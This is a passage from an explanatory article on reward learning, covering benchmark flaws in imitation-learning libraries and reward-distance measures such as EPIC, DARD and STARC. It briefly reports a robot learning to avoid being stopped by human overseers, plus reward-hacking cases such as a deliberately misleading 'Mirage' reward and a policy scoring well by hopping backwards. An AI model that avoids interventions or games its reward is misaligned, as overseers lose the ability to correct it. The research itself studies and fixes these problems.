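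Of the three GAIL implementations, CHAI's version in the imitation library and the one from Stable Baselines2 matched the expert when EarlyTerm rewarded staying, but did worse than random when it rewarded leaving. The version in the AIRL inventors' older code did the reverse. Someone who compared these programs only on a task like CartPole could have concluded that CHAI's GAIL was far better, even though the difference came from the sign of the reward.

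Other differences were unrelated to episode length. CHAI's AIRL came close to the expert at tracing a parabola, while the AIRL inventors' code did worse than random. The inventors' code did better at reaching goals in unfamiliar positions. Behavioural cloning usually scored either near the expert or near random. It did very well with noisy observations but failed at sorting and at tracing the parabola.

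Preference comparison did worse on Branching than the methods that learn from demonstrations. A demonstration shows the whole path, but preference comparison has to reach the goal by chance several times before it can learn much from the comparisons. On InitShift it was the only method that succeeded. This result is due more to the data than to the algorithms, because the expert's demonstrations contain no information about which end of the left branch is better, while preference comparison could compare clips from the learner's own starting point.

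On EarlyTerm, its results ranged from expert-level to random depending on the seed. The program compared clips of equal length, and every step earned the same reward, so every clip had the same total. The comparisons therefore provided no information about the reward, and the agent kept the reward set by its random starting values.

### Three repairs to preference comparison

Freire and colleagues suspected that preference comparison was getting stuck. If the agent first finds an excellent state halfway through training, the learned reward for that state is still arbitrary, and probably lower than for the decent states the agent already knows. The agent then learns to avoid the new state, so the program never collects the comparisons that would correct the reward.

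They tried three changes, each of which makes the compared clips more varied:

| Repair | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Train the policy more slowly, so that it stays varied for longer | Modest improvement on Branching | Little benefit on the hardest exploration problem |
| Act at random 10% of the time when recording clips | Large improvement in handling many inputs, better on Branching, and the most stable results | None found: similar to or better than the original on every task |
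| Pay a bonus for steps that are rare in past comparisons | Large improvement in handling many inputs, better on Branching | Poor results on the parabola and on unfamiliar goals |

The researchers think the bonus failed on those two tasks because the tasks have so many possible states that the agent kept exploring for too long. On a single complex benchmark, the gain from exploring and the loss from exploring too much might have cancelled out.

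These tests used preference-comparison code from CHAI's evaluating-rewards library, so the failures and repairs may not carry over to imitation's later implementation.

The results are good evidence that particular programs had particular faults, but much weaker evidence for ranking methods. With default settings, a low score may only mean that the settings were wrong, as probably happened with AIRL in the imitation benchmark. The preferences came from the true reward and contained no human error. The demonstrations came from an optimal expert and had as many steps as the training itself. That is far more than a person would normally provide, and it probably inflates behavioural cloning's scores. Freire and colleagues hoped that an algorithm that passes all the tasks would do well on realistic ones, but they didn't test this.

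### Little outside use, and a problem that persists

seals seems to have had very little use outside CHAI and FAR AI. By June 2025, Ecosyste.ms counted only seven forks, which are copies of the repository that other developers make to work on. The release notes mention external packages that build on seals without naming them. In *why could there be information leak*, a 2022 thread on the question-and-answer site AI Stack Exchange, a user with a project whose episodes could not have a fixed length was advised to try one of the seals wrappers. The error message in imitation has probably spread the idea further than seals itself, since far more people use that library.

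Researchers who want fixed-length episodes can also use the better-known DeepMind Control suite. Its tasks always run for 1,000 steps, while the Gym versions end when the agent falls, as *Mimicking Better by Matching the Approximate Action Distribution* (2023) notes. Many researchers still use the older benchmarks. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) includes CartPole with its usual stopping rule, and *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses Hopper, Walker and Ant from the standard collections.

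The bias still shows up in new results. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that AIRL and a variant of GAIL did poorly on a set of simplified Atari games, probably because their mostly negative rewards encouraged agents to end episodes early.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a similar effect when a human expert can stop a robot that is about to make a mistake. The researchers set the extra reward for fine-tuning to zero at every step, so the robot had nothing to learn from it. When each stop ended the episode, the robot still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate at the task collapsed. They solved this by having the learning algorithm treat each stop as an interruption, after which further reward would still have been possible.

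## EPIC: measuring the distance between two reward functions

The rollout method evaluates a learned reward by the behavior of a policy trained on it, so it can miss errors in the reward. Suppose the table-clearing robot can put a plate in the dishwasher, on the counter or on the floor. Its owner prefers them in that order, but the learned reward ranks the dishwasher first, the floor second and the counter last. The reward looks right as long as the dishwasher has room, because the robot puts every plate there, but once the dishwasher is full, the robot puts plates on the floor instead of the counter.

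Each check is also slow, because it requires training a policy from scratch. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) avoids this training. It comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which Gleave wrote with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Shane Legg at DeepMind and Jan Leike at OpenAI. They presented it at the ICLR conference in 2021.

The EPIC paper gives the example of a three-by-three grid with two reward functions, Path and Cliff. If every move succeeds, the same route is best under both, so the rollout method could treat them as equivalent. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff accepts a penalty of 1 to stay away from a drop with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1.

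Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards from several learning methods and trusting those that agree. This is weaker evidence, because methods trained on the same flawed data can produce the same error.

### Cancelling the shaping, then correlating

The first step removes potential shaping. For each transition from s to s', the corrected reward is

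C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM

where m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, taken over random actions and random next states, and M is the average of m over all states. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, every step out of s earns 1 less. The average m(s) falls by 1 too, so subtracting it cancels the change. The term γm(s') does the same for the potential of the next state, and γM removes any constant that is left.

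The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over the coverage distribution, which is the set of transitions, with their weights, on which the rewards are compared. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71 and exactly opposite ones 1.

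For example, an agent moves freely between two rooms, A and B, with γ = 0.5 and equal weight on all four transitions. The original reward pays 1 for ending a step in B. Shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2 gives a reward that looks quite different:

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original, corrected | Shaped, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
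| B to A | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first step makes the two columns match, so the distance is 0. Without that step, the correlation is 0.71 and the distance is 0.38. For the transition from A to B under the shaped reward, the averages are m(A) = 1, m(B) = −1 and M = 0, so the corrected value is 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5.

When there are too many states to list, the program estimates the averages from random samples. In PointMass, a task in which an agent moves along a line, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds. Training policies on the same rewards would have taken more than four hours. Gleave and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, the correlation between the returns of whole episodes. EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001 between two equivalent PointMass rewards, but the simpler measure gave 0.56 because episodes started in different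 places and shaping changed the return differently for each start.

### The regret bound

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward (its root mean square over the coverage distribution), and K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the two best policies do. For every transition, K times its weight in the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time. If one of the policies uses a transition that the coverage distribution omits, no value of K is large enough and the guarantee does not apply.

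The factor of 16 comes from three parts of the proof. After the rewards are corrected and rescaled, their average difference is at most 2D. The regret is at most 2K/(1 − γ) times that difference. Converting back to the original scale multiplies the result by up to 4‖R‖.

The bound applies even in untested environments that meet the coverage condition, and it shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does. But it is very loose. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 400 possible transitions. Uniform coverage gives each a weight of 1/400, and a policy may make one of them with certainty, so K can reach 400. If γ is 0.99 and every reward is 1 or −1, the bound is 640,000 × D. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret cannot exceed 200, and the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.0003. Even with perfect coverage, where K = 1, D would have to be below 0.125. The case for using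 EPIC in practice therefore rests on experiments.

### The PointMaze test

In PointMaze, a simulated point must go around a wall to reach a goal. The test maze has the wall in a different place, so a policy from the training maze runs into it. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards in the training maze: one by regression, which fits a reward function directly to the true reward's values, one by preference comparison, and two by versions of AIRL. They then trained new policies on each reward in both mazes, with nine random seeds.

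The table shows distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, for three coverage distributions. The distributions came from a policy that acts at random, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 36 | 34 | 26 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
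| Preferences | 69 | 100 | 57 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Using only data from the training maze, EPIC clearly separated the two rewards that worked from the two AIRL rewards that didn't. It was less good at finer distinctions. The regression reward had a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than the preference reward did, yet policies trained on it did worse in the test maze. The sample is also small, with only four learned rewards in two widely separated groups.

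The AIRL results are odd. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the training maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed in that same maze. The rewards were apparently reasonable for the steps that AIRL's own policies took and wrong for many others, even though AIRL's inventors had designed it to produce rewards that transfer. The comparison may be unfair to AIRL, because the researchers tuned the settings for preference comparison but ran AIRL mostly with the defaults of an early version of the imitation library. AIRL's later benchmark results suggest that settings matter a lot, though each AIRL reward here was the best of five runs.

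Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to get a misleadingly good score. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. A random policy rarely gets there and an expert almost never does. Mirage therefore looked better than any learned reward under random coverage, and as good as the true reward under expert coverage. The flaw showed up only under the mixture, because the expert half often took the agent round the wall and the random half made it stray from the goal.

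Unlike the researchers, who knew where the mirage was, someone checking an unfamiliar reward can only choose broad coverage and hope it includes the reward's faults. Coverage that leaves out the goal can also make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined the random policy to a small square away from the goal, the regression reward's distance rose from 0.036 to 0.705, about the same as that of the worse AIRL reward.

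### Impossible transitions

EPIC's first step averages over random pairs of states, many of which are physically impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across the room. A learned reward was never trained on such transitions, so its values there can be arbitrary.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, showed that this can ruin the comparison. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws the next states from a model of how the environment behaves. If S' is a state the agent could reach from s, and S'' a state it could reach from s', the corrected reward is

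C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + average of [γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

where A is a random action. The second step is the same as EPIC's.

They tested both measures in Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, the simulated arm task. The distances below are measured from the true reward under random coverage and multiplied by 1,000. All figures are averages over five runs.

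| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but random on impossible steps | 642 | 0 | 12.2 | 529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 690 | 28 | 12.0 | 182 | 50 | 82.3 |
| Regression on shuffled steps | 14 | 12 | 11.9 | 27 | 31 | 80.4 |
| Preferences | 697 | 110 | 10.8 | 165 | 64 | 32.8 |

The two regression rows are the best evidence for the diagnosis. The second regression reward was trained on randomly paired states, including impossible pairs, and its EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls was 0.014, compared with 0.690 for the first. Policies trained on the two rewards did equally well. In Reacher, the preference reward was slightly closer to the true reward by EPIC distance than the regression reward was, but policies trained on the preference reward got less than half the return.

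Wulfe and colleagues chose the Bouncing Balls inputs to make learned rewards unreliable on impossible steps, so EPIC's result there is close to a worst case. The Reacher rewards had ordinary inputs. DARD ranked the two learned rewards correctly in Reacher, but the gap between 50 and 64 is a poor indication of how badly the second one failed.

DARD also needs a model of the environment. A learned model worked nearly as well as the simulator in most of the tests, but the method relies on the environment behaving the same way after deployment. EPIC does not, which matters because a transition that is impossible now could become possible later. Wulfe and colleagues found DARD unsuitable for PointMaze because neighbouring steps there earn almost the same reward, so small errors in the learned reward outweigh the differences.

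### Bounding regret from below

Under EPIC's regret bound, a small distance implies low regret, but a large distance need not imply high regret, as Gleave and colleagues pointed out. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well, so no difference between rewards can cause regret.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), which Gleave co-authored, makes two further criticisms. One is that EPIC's bound compares regret with the size of the rewards, when it should compare it with the gap between the best and worst returns that any policy can achieve. For example, two rewards might give the same huge values to impossible steps but small, opposite values to possible ones. If the coverage distribution includes the impossible steps, they dominate the correlation and the EPIC distance is close to 0, yet the best policy under one reward is the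 worst under the other. The bound still holds, but ‖R‖ is so large that the bound is too loose to be useful.

The other criticism is that EPIC can treat two rewards as different even when they rank all policies identically. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Giving both states a reward of 1 has the same average as giving one state 2 and the other 0, so the choice makes no difference to the agent, but EPIC treats the two rewards as different. Skalse and colleagues add that some of EPIC's proofs fail when the two steps use different distributions, which its definition allows.

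Their solution is a family of measures called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). The version they tested most replaces each reward with

C(s, a) = average over next states s' of [R(s, a, s') + γV(s') − V(s)]

where V(s) is the return that a fixed policy, such as acting at random, can expect from s. This removes both potential shaping and differences that average out over next states. The measure then divides each reward by its size and takes the distance d between the results. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for some positive constants L and U that don't depend on the two rewards,

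L × range × d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × range × d

where the range is the gap between the best and worst possible returns. The regret here covers any change of policy that the learned reward doesn't count as a loss. EPIC's original bound covers only the best policies, which real training rarely finds. Any other measure with both bounds must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC, a moderate improvement considering how much stronger STARC's theory is. In Reacher, where the program had to estimate STARC from samples, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The distance between the true reward and its exact opposite was 1.71. The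 estimates put the five tested rewards in the right order, but a user couldn't have told from a distance of 0.90 that the true reward and its shaped copy were equivalent. Skalse and colleagues think sampling noise inflated the estimates, since noise can only add to a sum of absolute differences.

STARC also has to estimate V for each reward. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that this can take about as much computation as some methods of training a policy, and direct comparison was meant to avoid that training. The objection is fair for large environments, although estimating the value of one fixed policy is generally easier than finding a good policy.

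### Missing transitions

Nyanhongo and colleagues considered cases where researchers have recorded rewards for some transitions but have no function to compute the rest. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 possible pairs of start and end cells. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions, so at least 96% of the values needed for EPIC's averages are missing.

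Leaving out the missing values doesn't solve the problem, because shaping cancels only if the averages for all states run over the same next states. If the data for each cell cover only its neighbours, the averages include different potentials in different parts of the grid, and some of the shaping remains. DARD uses more realistic transitions, but Nyanhongo and colleagues report that it is still highly sensitive to gaps in the data.

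Their own measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds further averages to the first step, which lets it handle a wider variety of samples but makes the formula more complicated. They tested it in domains from simple grids to the video game StarCraft II. In one experiment they inferred rewards from the behaviour of different agents and used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from. They report that rewards from the same agent were more alike under their measure than under the earlier ones.

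### Later uses, and a weak link to benchmark scores

Other researchers have used EPIC to assess rewards and to train them. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Juan Rocamonde, one of the developers of the imitation library, and colleagues took rewards from models that score how well an image matches a sentence, such as a description of a kneeling robot. They measured the EPIC distance between these rewards and human labels, and found that the rewards from larger models were closer to the labels. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) introduced REDS, a method that learns a reward from videos divided into subtasks. It trains the reward by minimising its EPIC distance to a target reward.

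*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. It presents BIRD, a benchmark for systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code based on the results. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the task's reference reward for four systems, on ten robot-arm tasks and four simulated-body tasks, with ten seeds each.

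The generated rewards were much closer to the reference than random ones. On the arm tasks, their distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But five rounds of revision generally didn't bring them closer. On the arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of system and task, and rose in 10. Distance also barely predicted performance. Its rank correlation with benchmark score was −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on the others, whereas a useful predictor would have had a strongly negative correlation.

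This is a good reason to be wary of using EPIC to choose between fairly good rewards, but the test was unfavourable to EPIC in several ways. The coverage came only from competent policies, and the same kind of coverage failed to expose Mirage. On six of the ten arm tasks, typical systems already score near the maximum, so there is little difference in performance to predict. Each policy also had a fixed training budget, which favours rewards that are easy to learn from. EPIC is designed to ignore how easy a reward is to learn from, so a sparse reward and a helpfully shaped version of it have a distance of 0, even if a policy learns much faster from the shaped one.

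A reference reward can also be a poor standard. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that policies could score well on the reference rewards for walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid without walking or crawling as a person would. One scripted policy scored well by hopping while facing backwards. The EPIC analysis did not include those humanoid tasks, but a generated reward that differed from such a reference might be better.
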